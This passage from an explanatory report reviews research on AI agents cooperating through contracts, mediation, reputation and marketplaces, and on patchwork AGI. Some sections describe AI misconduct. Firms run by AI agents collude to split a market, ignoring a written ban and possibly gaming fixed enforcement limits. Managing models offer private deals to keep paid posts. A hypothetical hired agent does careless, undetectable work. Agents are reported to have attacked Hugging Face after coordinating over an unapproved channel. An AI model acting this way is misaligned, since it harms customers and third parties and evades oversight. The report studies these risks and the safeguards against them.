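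*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether language models would join a group whose members could punish and reward each other. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between that group and one without sanctions, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's shared pot. Spending 1 token on punishment took 3 tokens from the target.

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) |
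|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 93% by the end | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 |

o1-mini mostly stayed out of the institution and contributed little, so offering one was not enough to make it cooperate. Joining did not guarantee high contributions either, as o3-mini with medium reasoning shows. GPT-4o joined almost every time but hardly ever punished anyone, so punishment itself can't have kept its contributions up, though the threat of it might have. With high reasoning, o3-mini earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that each copy would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The punishments appear to have taken away more tokens than the extra contributions added, although the results varied a lot between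 runs.

A group can avoid the second dilemma by giving one member the job of punishing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of five. A manager saw what each member contributed and had tokens to spend on punishments and rewards. Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases and Qwen Plus never did. With one, Grok 3 contributed in every case and Qwen Plus in 56 to 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager.

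Most of this rise probably didn't come from the manager. In that comparison, only the groups with a manager could send messages. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed messages but no manager, Grok 3 reached 95% and Qwen Plus 62%. If these models had cared only about their own payoffs, messages should have made no difference, so the rules were not the only thing affecting their behaviour.

Groups of five different models that could all send messages give a cleaner comparison. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated 99 to 100% of the time. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five combinations that included Qwen Plus, and barely changed in the sixth. The manager therefore made a moderate difference, and only in groups that included Qwen Plus, a persistent free-rider.

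These percentages count even a single-token contribution as cooperation, so they can be high when agents contribute little. The results also vary between sets of games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one baseline and 55.5% in another that seems to have used the same rules.

### A market in which cooperation is the problem

All these experiments measure success by how well the players do, but outside the laboratory, players can do well at someone else's expense. In the story behind the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that two sellers both charge the highest price. With contracts, CoopEval's models achieved 71% of the possible gain from cooperating. If the game had included customers, they would have paid higher prices as a result. Tewolde and colleagues recognise the danger of collusion and advise caution in using their results.

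*Institutional AI* reports an experiment that uses rules outside the models to stop collusion between AI agents. Two firms run by AI agents sell the same two products. In each round they decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can keep prices up by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its rival. Earlier research found that language models do this without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

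The experiment compares three versions of this market. In the first, nothing restrains the firms. In the second, the prompt prohibits collusion. In the third, a program that doesn't use a language model checks public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both changing their output together. It warns a suspected firm, then fines it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and can finally suspend it from the market. A firm that returns to competing can earn credits that reduce its fines.

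The researchers ran each version 90 times. They paired each model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measures how far the firms divided the market compared with ordinary competition between two firms.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
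| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition changes what the models read but not what they earn, a comparison that CoopEval lacks. It had almost no effect on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings. This is strong evidence that penalties can work where instructions fail. It is imperfect because the firms under enforcement also read a new notice about their status every round, which may have been harder to ignore than a fixed prohibition.

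The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, whereas perfectly rational firms would have foreseen the fines and avoided them. Since fines reduce profits, the 16% drop in profit doesn't show how much customers would have gained.

The score is also somewhat circular, because it measures concentration and specialisation, which the enforcement program monitors and punishes. Firms might learn to keep both just below the limits while still holding prices up, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed limits invite this kind of gaming. They also tuned the penalties in trial runs of the same market, so the rules might work less well in a different one.

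Whether more cooperation is good depends on who is left out of the agreement. A contract that fines sellers for cutting prices would have the same form as one that fines agents for sending junk data, and the contract mechanism in CoopEval would enforce both equally well.

### From games to real markets

These experiments make it likely that outside rules can change how real agents behave, but they are weak evidence of how much, mainly because the researchers guaranteed enforcement. In CoopEval, every payment arrives, every mediator follows its announced plan and every record is accurate.

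Real judges make mistakes. If the automatic judge that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built for agents' logs were used in the data swap, the smallest fine that deters cheating would rise from 1 to about 1.8, and honest agents would sometimes be fined.

Free enforcement probably also distorts the comparison between mechanisms. Contracts and mediation scored highest in CoopEval, but they also depend most on a reliable outsider. Repetition needs only two agents that can recognise each other and remember what happened, so it might work better than contracts in a market with slow courts and unreliable judges.

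The agents in CoopEval also had no way to attack the rules. They couldn't return under a new name, bribe a mediator or write fake reviews, all of which are possible in open markets. An enforcer may have interests of its own. When Seyedin and colleagues paid the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round, most of the models began offering private deals to win or keep the job. Groups of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections.

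The size of the gain depends on where the agents start. CoopEval's models started near zero because they had instructions to care only about their own points. In the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something almost every time without any manager, so new rules could barely raise that rate. Real agents will probably fall between these extremes, depending on what their principals tell them. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

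Reputation among human traders is the best available precedent, because researchers have studied it both in the laboratory and in real markets. Reputation helped in both settings. Bolton and colleagues cite studies of online auctions in which sellers with good records were more likely to sell and could charge more. But the laboratory experiment overstated the benefit, because its records were automatic and always true, while on eBay people left feedback after only about half of trades. The feedback they did leave was not always honest. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2010) found that buyers and sellers rated each other in return for the ratings they received, which distorted the records and reduced trust and trade. Its evidence also suggests that changing how feedback flows through the system can make it more accurate.

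## What no outside mechanism can supply

Some obstacles to cooperation would remain even if escrow cost nothing and every judge were accurate. Enforcement in CoopEval was free and perfect, yet even with contracts the models missed a fifth of the possible gains from cooperating. Its games were also simpler than most negotiations, because each player knew what every outcome was worth to the others.

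### Private values

In an earlier example, a seller's agent with a limit of 60 and a buyer's agent with a limit of 80 missed a sale because neither knew the other's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no protocol can fully solve this problem under the following conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single item. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are independent.
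- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale is worthwhile.
- Both traders care only about their average gain.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no set of rules leads self-interested traders to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

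The theorem covers every way of negotiating, because a trusted program could reproduce any of them by asking each trader for its value and then making the offers that the trader would have made. So if no such program can bring about every worthwhile sale while giving traders a reason to answer honestly, no other procedure can bring about every worthwhile sale either. The theorem also assumes that both sides carry out the sale they agree on, so better enforcement doesn't help.

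Getting traders to report their values honestly costs money. Suppose the program charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Each trader's report then affects whether the sale happens but not the price that trader faces, so neither trader has a reason to lie. But if the seller's value is 60 and the buyer's is 80, the buyer pays 60, the seller receives 80, and someone else has to supply the missing 20.

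In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. The probability density of a positive gap is 1 − *g*, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6.

The honest program would need an average subsidy of 1/6, which is everything the sales are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other scheme could achieve all these sales with less. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4. The average gain is then

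∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

This is about 84% of 1/6, so the traders lose about 16% of the gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones that would gain them the least.

A simple game reaches this limit. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the seller with a limit of 60 and the buyer with a limit of 80 played this game on a scale from 0 to 100, the seller would ask for 65 and the buyer would offer about 62, so they would miss the sale even under the best available rules.

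A marketplace run for profit would do worse. A broker that controls all trade in this example makes the most money by arranging a sale only when the gap is at least 1/2. The average gain falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of that.

The loss shrinks towards zero when many buyers and sellers compete. It disappears if everyone knows that a particular price is below the buyer's value and above the seller's, because the two can trade at that price. The theorem therefore matters most for one-off deals between two parties. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, gives examples such as mergers, labour contracts and patent negotiations.

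### What agents could prove about themselves

The theorem might not apply if AI agents can prove some of what they know. Sometimes disclosure needs no special device. For example, the seller of a sound car shows an inspection report, and buyers assume the worst about a seller who shows none. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case where disclosure fails. Two countries dispute some territory, and one of them could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the rival could then attack, so the strong country refuses. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and they go to war.

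In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, conditional disclosure, each agent commits to reveal its information only to agents that have made a matching commitment to reveal theirs and to act as agreed. An agent that deviates learns nothing and is punished. They prove that efficient outcomes can then be equilibria, because the agents can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, the buyer's and seller's agents could both commit to splitting the difference, reveal their limits of 80 and 60, and trade at 70.

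To do this, the agents have to read each other's commitments, but the code that shows how an agent will act may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent refused to disclose. Agents from different developers might still be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought no human institution or AI system was transparent enough for their scheme.

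*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the sale of inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's design, agents for both sides examine the idea inside tamper-resistant hardware, which either releases the idea and the payment together or deletes everything. If an invention is worth 10 with the buyer's investment and 4 without it, the paper's bargaining formula gives the inventor 7 and the buyer 3. The protection is limited, because the hardware providers would gain from colluding to steal a sufficiently valuable secret.

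Willingness to pay is harder to prove than a fact about a car or an invention. A buyer's agent could show the seller its instructions, which might set a limit of 80. But a principal who expects this can write 65 instead, at the risk of missing some deals. The principal then shades the offer just as the agent did before, so the theorem applies again. Disclosure therefore helps most when an outsider could inspect the private information.

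Disclosure can also hurt an agent when the other side discloses nothing. If the buyer's agent proves that it would pay 80, the seller's agent can demand 79. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when the other side would use information this way, an agent can end up worse off than if it had been unable to prove anything. The recipient needs to be careful too. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a player truthfully reveals its next move to a cautious opponent. The opponent changes course, which raises the first player's payoff from 2 to 3.

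### Work that nobody can check

Some actions leave no evidence for even a perfect judge to examine. Suppose a firm's agent hires another agent to search a program for security flaws. A careful search costs 6 and a quick look costs 1. There is a 20% chance that the program has a serious flaw, which only the careful search would find. The hired agent always reports that it found nothing after a quick look, but it also gives that report after 80% of careful searches. Its log shows which files it opened, but it can open every file without searching any of them carefully.

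A judge who sees only the agent's report and the log can't tell careful work from careless work, so no deposit will deter carelessness. The firm could instead pay a bonus for each serious flaw found. A bonus of 25 is worth 5 on average to a careful agent, which just covers the extra cost of the search. But the bonus gives the agent a reason to exaggerate minor problems. Most careful agents will also earn no bonus on any given job, so they need enough money to keep going through a run of clean programs. Alternatively, the firm could hide a few known flaws in the program and see whether the agent finds them. This partly checks the agent's effort, as long as the agent can't recognise the planted flaws.

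Even when a judge can see everything, the contract may not specify what the agent should have done. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything and because extra terms cost money to write and enforce. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal information. Some gaps are deliberate, since the parties may prefer to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also considers complete contracts infeasible for AI systems.

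The agent searching for flaws might find one in a component that another company wrote and thousands of firms use. Its contract doesn't specify whether to warn that company, tell only the client, or test the flaw further. A human contractor would know roughly what the law and professional custom require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work largely because outside institutions supply such implied terms.

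This is partly an argument for infrastructure, because a court or arbiter can fill the gap afterwards. But the agent has to act before anyone rules, so it needs to predict the ruling. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can make this connection between a contract and the institutions around it, which would mean changing the AI system itself.

### When everyone expects defection

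Mutual defection usually remains an equilibrium under the mechanisms that make cooperation stable, but some mechanisms make it easier to escape than others.

Suppose agents play the data swap repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Some follow the strict rule of cooperating until the other defects, and the rest always defect. Their expected total points are:

| | Against a strict-rule agent | Against a constant defector |
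|---|---|---|
| **Strict-rule agent** | 10 | 4 |
| **Constant defector** | 7 | 5 |

The strict rule does better only if more than a quarter of an agent's possible partners follow it. Below that level, agents that try to cooperate lose points and have a reason to stop, even though every record is accurate and the chance of meeting again is high.

Contracts make it easier for agents to escape mutual defection, because an agent that offers a mutual contract isn't bound if the other refuses. If preparing the offer lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and mutual cooperation raises it by 1, the offer is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 10%.

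Agents can also fail to cooperate because there are several good outcomes and they disagree about which to choose. One firm's agent might insist on splitting the profits from a joint data set equally, while the other firm's agent insists on splitting them by how much data each firm supplied. Either split is better than no deal, but there is no deal if neither agent gives way. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that even their conditional devices work only if agents agree on a target or are flexible about it.

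### Agents that stay out

An optional device binds only the agents that choose to use it. In Stephenson and colleagues' design, if either side refuses to use the secure hardware, the inventor goes back to keeping the idea secret.

An agent can profit by staying out of a contract. In CoopEval's public goods game, suppose two of the three players sign a contract to contribute and the third refuses. Each signer ends with 1 point, the same as if nobody had contributed, and the outsider gets 2. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign, a player who refuses gets 1 point instead of 1.5. But one stubborn or broken agent can then block the contract, as with the assurance contract for ten firms.

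Honest companies may also have reasons to stay out. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments can require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A company with enough bargaining power to dictate its terms has little to gain from a neutral mediator.

In the model of medieval judges, otherwise honest traders cheated anyone who hadn't consulted the judge, which made ignoring the system expensive. An agent marketplace could be less harsh and require escrow for every trade. This works only if the marketplace is valuable enough that agents won't trade elsewhere.

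### The skill that agents still need

Agents also have to understand a mechanism, propose or recognise good terms, and act on them. The models in CoopEval had trouble with each step. In the trust game, the contracts most models proposed made cooperation stable only 50 to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". With mediation, GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain from cooperation across the four social dilemmas, while the four strongest models achieved 76 to 87%.

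The clearest evidence of a skill floor comes from the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a separate check. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can hunt alone for a smaller but safer reward. Neither gains by abandoning a joint hunt, so each only needs to be confident that the other will take part. The table shows average points, where 5 is the best result for both players.

| Mechanism | All six models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
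|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contracts | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediation | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 4.89 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

Contracts did almost nothing for the two weaker models, although every other mechanism helped them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Reputation ranked last in the social dilemmas but first here, probably because a partner's record shows whether that partner is likely to join the hunt. Choosing a suitable mechanism therefore takes skill, because its effect depends on the models and the situation.

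GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-30B was the cheapest model in the test, so today's best models would probably do well in a game as simple as a stag hunt. But a supply agreement between two firms is much harder to understand, and many principals will use cheap models.

These results weaken the claim that infrastructure can replace cooperative skill. Infrastructure can largely replace goodwill, since capable models told to be selfish still cooperated under contracts. But to write a good contract, an agent has to predict how others will respond to penalties, and it would use the same ability to design an effective threat. If developers have to train this ability into their models before infrastructure works, then infrastructure hasn't removed the need for dangerous skills, as it was supposed to.

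The best reply is that most agents don't need to write contracts. An expert can write a template once, and agents can fill in the price and the date. Even Christoffersen and colleagues' agents, which couldn't read or write, managed with templates. A marketplace could also apply a standard escrow agreement unless an agent opted out. Fewer agents would then stay out through ignorance, and each would have reason to expect the others to take part.

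Templates reduce the skill an agent needs, but it still has to notice when a standard contract doesn't fit its situation or favours the company that wrote it. A template also can't reveal a buyer's true limit or show how carefully an agent searched for flaws. CoopEval can't show how much templates would help, because its models had to write their own proposals. A useful follow-up would give GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B a ready-made contract for the stag hunt, to find out whether they had trouble writing the terms or understanding them.

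## Whether the same infrastructure makes capable agents more powerful

An agent skilled enough to write a good contract can also write one that favours its own principal. Infrastructure could therefore benefit everyone who uses it and still leave people with the best agents much further ahead. It could also let groups of agents do things that no member could do alone. Evidence on these dangers comes from markets with both strong and weak agents, and from tasks where teams of agents compete with single agents.

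### How strong and weak agents divide the gains

Suppose an escrow service makes a sale possible between a seller who would accept as little as 60 and a buyer who would pay up to 80. Two agents that bargain equally well might settle on 70, and each side would gain 10. If the seller's agent bargains much better, it might get 78, and the seller would gain 18 and the buyer 2. The buyer is still better off than without escrow, when neither side would gain anything, but the seller gains 16 more than the buyer.

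Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this kind of gap with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received 100 dollars to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. A Claude agent then represented each person, posting items, haggling and closing deals in ordinary language without consulting them.

The company ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

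In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. To compare prices, Anthropic used the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

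The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices or sales, so a tougher prompt probably wouldn't have made up for a weaker model.

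The participants were volunteers from one company, and nobody had much at stake. Opus may also have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate its effect on prices. More deals aren't always better, since one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

All four versions of the experiment were markets with the same rules, which is the more important limit for the case against infrastructure. The experiment compares models but has no version without a market, so it cannot show whether the market widened the gap between people or whether Haiku's users would have done even worse without it. A version with fixed prices would have helped show how much of Opus's advantage depends on haggling.

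CoopEval does include a baseline without any mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues report payoffs for each model. The table compares Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, which did best under contracts, with GPT-4o, which did worst. As before, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini's lead | Largest gap among all six models |
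|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | −0.132 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Repetition | 0.650 | 0.496 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mediation | 0.853 | 0.243 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Contracts | 1.138 | 0.450 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.200 | 0.344 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.089 | 0.259 | −0.17 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o and Gemini both earned more with repetition, mediation or contracts than with no mechanism. Contracts and mediation more than doubled the gap between their earnings, while repetition roughly halved it. Under reputation, GPT-4o earned more than Gemini, and with the longer reputation records Gemini earned less than it had with no mechanism.

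The gap under contracts is probably wide because payments between players let one of them earn more than its share of full cooperation. Gemini's average of 1.138 is above the 1 that everyone gets when all cooperate, so some of it came from other players. Repetition keeps the payoffs of the original game, and a simple rule such as copying the other player's last move works well. GPT-4o did slightly better under repetition than under contracts, although contracts produced much more cooperation overall. A person with a weak agent and a designer who wants the largest total payoff might therefore choose different mechanisms.

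With only three runs of each pairing, the difference between gaps of 0.15 and 0.27 could be luck, though the difference between 0.15 and 0.69 is probably real. Factors other than skill also affect the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557 under contracts, below the much cheaper Qwen3-30B, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. GPT-4o started below zero because it sometimes cooperated with models that defected, so part of its gain came from no longer being exploited.

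### What agents can do together

A larger worry is that infrastructure might turn many limited agents into one very capable group. Researchers usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, as a single model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. They call this patchwork AGI.

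Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find news and official filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth runs the calculations, and the first writes the summary. Each agent may lack some of the skills the job requires, but together they have them all. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favor such groups, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and a leading model costs too much for routine work.

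Infrastructure matters to this hypothesis because agents have to find each other, pass on work and pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues consider MCP and A2A critical to the scenario and think such standards may matter as much as improvements in agents' skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If the cost falls almost to zero, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. The change could also be sudden, for example after someone releases a much better program for dividing tasks among agents.

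Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis, and part of the reason for proposing it has weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest agents now often complete tasks that take a day or more, and an agent that can do more alone has less need of a network to be general. But capable agents can form networks too, so it is still an open question what a group adds.

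#### When teams beat single agents

Whether this infrastructure makes capable agents more powerful depends first on whether their work divides naturally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%, because its members could study filings, news and operations at the same time.

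On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst scored 17% compared with the single agent's 57%. Making an item in the game might take three steps, each depending on the one before. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, and use much of its budget on messages about things a single agent could see at once. Across all tasks and team types, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than a single agent.

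In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains well under half of the variation in performance.

Many reported gains from teamwork come from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies that compared teams with single models. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single model that answered once, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and use its most common answer. In one study, a model that answered once was right 67.0% of the time. A debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a vote among five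 separate answers raised it to 74.7%.

Agent teams may also cost more than they are worth. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

These results may have little bearing on agents with different principals, because those agents usually have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information about the right answer when all the agents already have the same evidence. By contrast, two firms' agents each know their own firm's prices, stocks and customers, so no single agent could do their joint work unless one firm handed over its records.

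Having different evidence isn't enough, though. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, debating agents that each held part of the evidence scored worse than if they had guessed. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each problem between two agents and compared the pair with one agent that saw the whole problem. Of the 11 models, the weakest ones succeeded about half as often in pairs. Agents invented facts, didn't ask for missing information, failed to combine the two halves, or accepted their partner's answer without checking it.

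The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, and instructions aimed at those four mistakes recovered a substantial part of it. This is compatible with the finding that capable models outgrow collaboration, because a better model wastes less when it works with others but also needs their help less when it could do the whole job itself. Where information or permissions stay divided between principals, only the first effect applies, so cooperation between agents should become more productive as models improve.

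*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) tested teams that learned from earlier problems how to divide roles and run a discussion. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7%, while their strongest member averaged 58.7% using the same amount of computation. Choosing the right answer whenever any member had found it alone would have given 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member solved alone. Across eight benchmarks, the gain was closely related to how easily a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, with larger gains where this was easier.

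In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and teams reliably solved one task that no single agent could. A team of four also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits, smaller than the best known human solution. Communication could do more harm than good when computing time was short or the agents had no clear measure of progress.

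How people organise the team also matters. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 hard mathematics problems under three arrangements. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems and a team of four solved 57%. A more elaborate organisation, which explored several approaches and had a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. The last two results differ by only about five problems.

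A shared folder and a procedure for checking answers let groups of agents do more without any change to the model, so the claim that infrastructure adds no capability is false for groups. Whether the added capability is dangerous depends on the task. Teams do well on tasks that give clear signs of progress and divide into parts. These include harmless tasks, such as packing shapes and proving theorems, but also attacks on computer systems.

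Most of these teams worked for one operator towards one goal, so they did not need escrow or contracts. Those devices could let agents with different owners form similar teams. The studies therefore show roughly what agents could gain once infrastructure has solved the problem of trust, though bargaining and checking would reduce that gain.

#### Agents that make their own channel

Agents sometimes improvise their own infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved.

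The incident weakens the hope that people could prevent dangerous cooperation by not building official protocols. It also shows that identity checks and commitment devices have limits, since agents that already share a goal don't need to bind each other. But official infrastructure could still be dangerous, because a widely used protocol could connect agents that belong to thousands of owners and let them pay each other, whereas the improvised board connected only agents inside one company's systems.

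### Harm to people outside the agreement

Two agents can both gain from a deal at someone else's expense. Suppose two sellers split 100 customers, who each buy one item, and each item costs the seller 6. Competition keeps the price at 7, so each seller earns 50. If both charge 10 and the customers still buy, each earns 200. But a seller that drops its price to 9 takes all the customers and earns 300. This is why price-fixing agreements tend to collapse, and courts won't enforce them.

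A smart contract might help two sellers keep their prices high. If each agrees to pay the other a fine of more than 100 for charging less than 10, neither gains by undercutting. Together the sellers gain 300, and their customers lose 300. If the higher price drives some customers away, customers lose more than the sellers gain.

Withholding contracts doesn't prevent collusion either. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. They suggest searching transaction records for signs such as matching prices or circular payments. The two-firm experiment described earlier supports using outside rules here, since fines reduced collusion while a written prohibition hardly did.

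Some harm comes from ordinary use. Agents that share a database may fill it with repetitive summaries, which makes it slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a fee that rises with how much a new entry repeats existing ones, so an agent whose text is 95% redundant would pay much more than one that adds something new. They also suggest very small taxes on messages and offers, because an agent that can negotiate for almost nothing has no reason to stop. Similarly, a deposit on restaurant bookings would discourage an assistant from reserving far more tables than its user needs.

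Some people will have only a cheap agent, and others will have none and will deal with other people's agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that unequal access to agents could increase existing inequality, because whoever has the best systems for directing agents earns more and can then afford more of them. A marketplace can make this worse if sellers come to expect buyers to have agents and stop serving those who don't.

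The results from Anthropic suggest that ordinary complaints won't reveal these losses. Reputation systems and dispute resolution rely on victims knowing that something went wrong. Haiku's users rated their deals as fair as Opus's users did, so they would have had no reason to leave a bad review or ask for a refund, and nobody had broken an agreement. To find the problem, a marketplace would have to compare the prices that different agents get for similar goods. It could then warn users or change the rules.

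### Infrastructure that restrains strong agents

The same tools can reduce the advantage of a strong agent. A supermarket customer pays the marked price even if they are bad at haggling. An agent marketplace could likewise require fixed prices, use standard contracts or limit the payments agents may demand from each other. In the sale where the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 80, a fixed price of 70 gives each side 10, whichever agent is cleverer. But that price would prevent some worthwhile sales, such as one between a seller with a limit of 72 and a buyer with a limit of 80.

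Infrastructure can also control who takes part and how much they do. Tomašev and colleagues respond to patchwork AGI with a design for governed agent markets, in which several safeguards overlap so that the failure of one isn't fatal:

- An agent may enter only if it has an identity that leads to a legal owner, and if it passes tests that include reliable shutdown.
- Approved gateways control which outside data agents can reach, and people check actions with serious consequences before they take effect.
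- Agents put down a deposit before important tasks and lose it for malicious or negligent work.
- Automatic limits slow or pause trading when activity between agents suddenly rises.
- Barriers separate parts of the market, so that an agent that runs code cannot directly call one that holds sensitive data.
- Owners are liable for harm, and insurers charge more for riskier agents.

Several of these devices also help agents cooperate. A verified identity makes an agent easier to trust and to exclude, and a deposit protects customers as well as people outside the deal. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and regulate dealings between agents much more easily than they can inspect the reasoning inside one powerful model.

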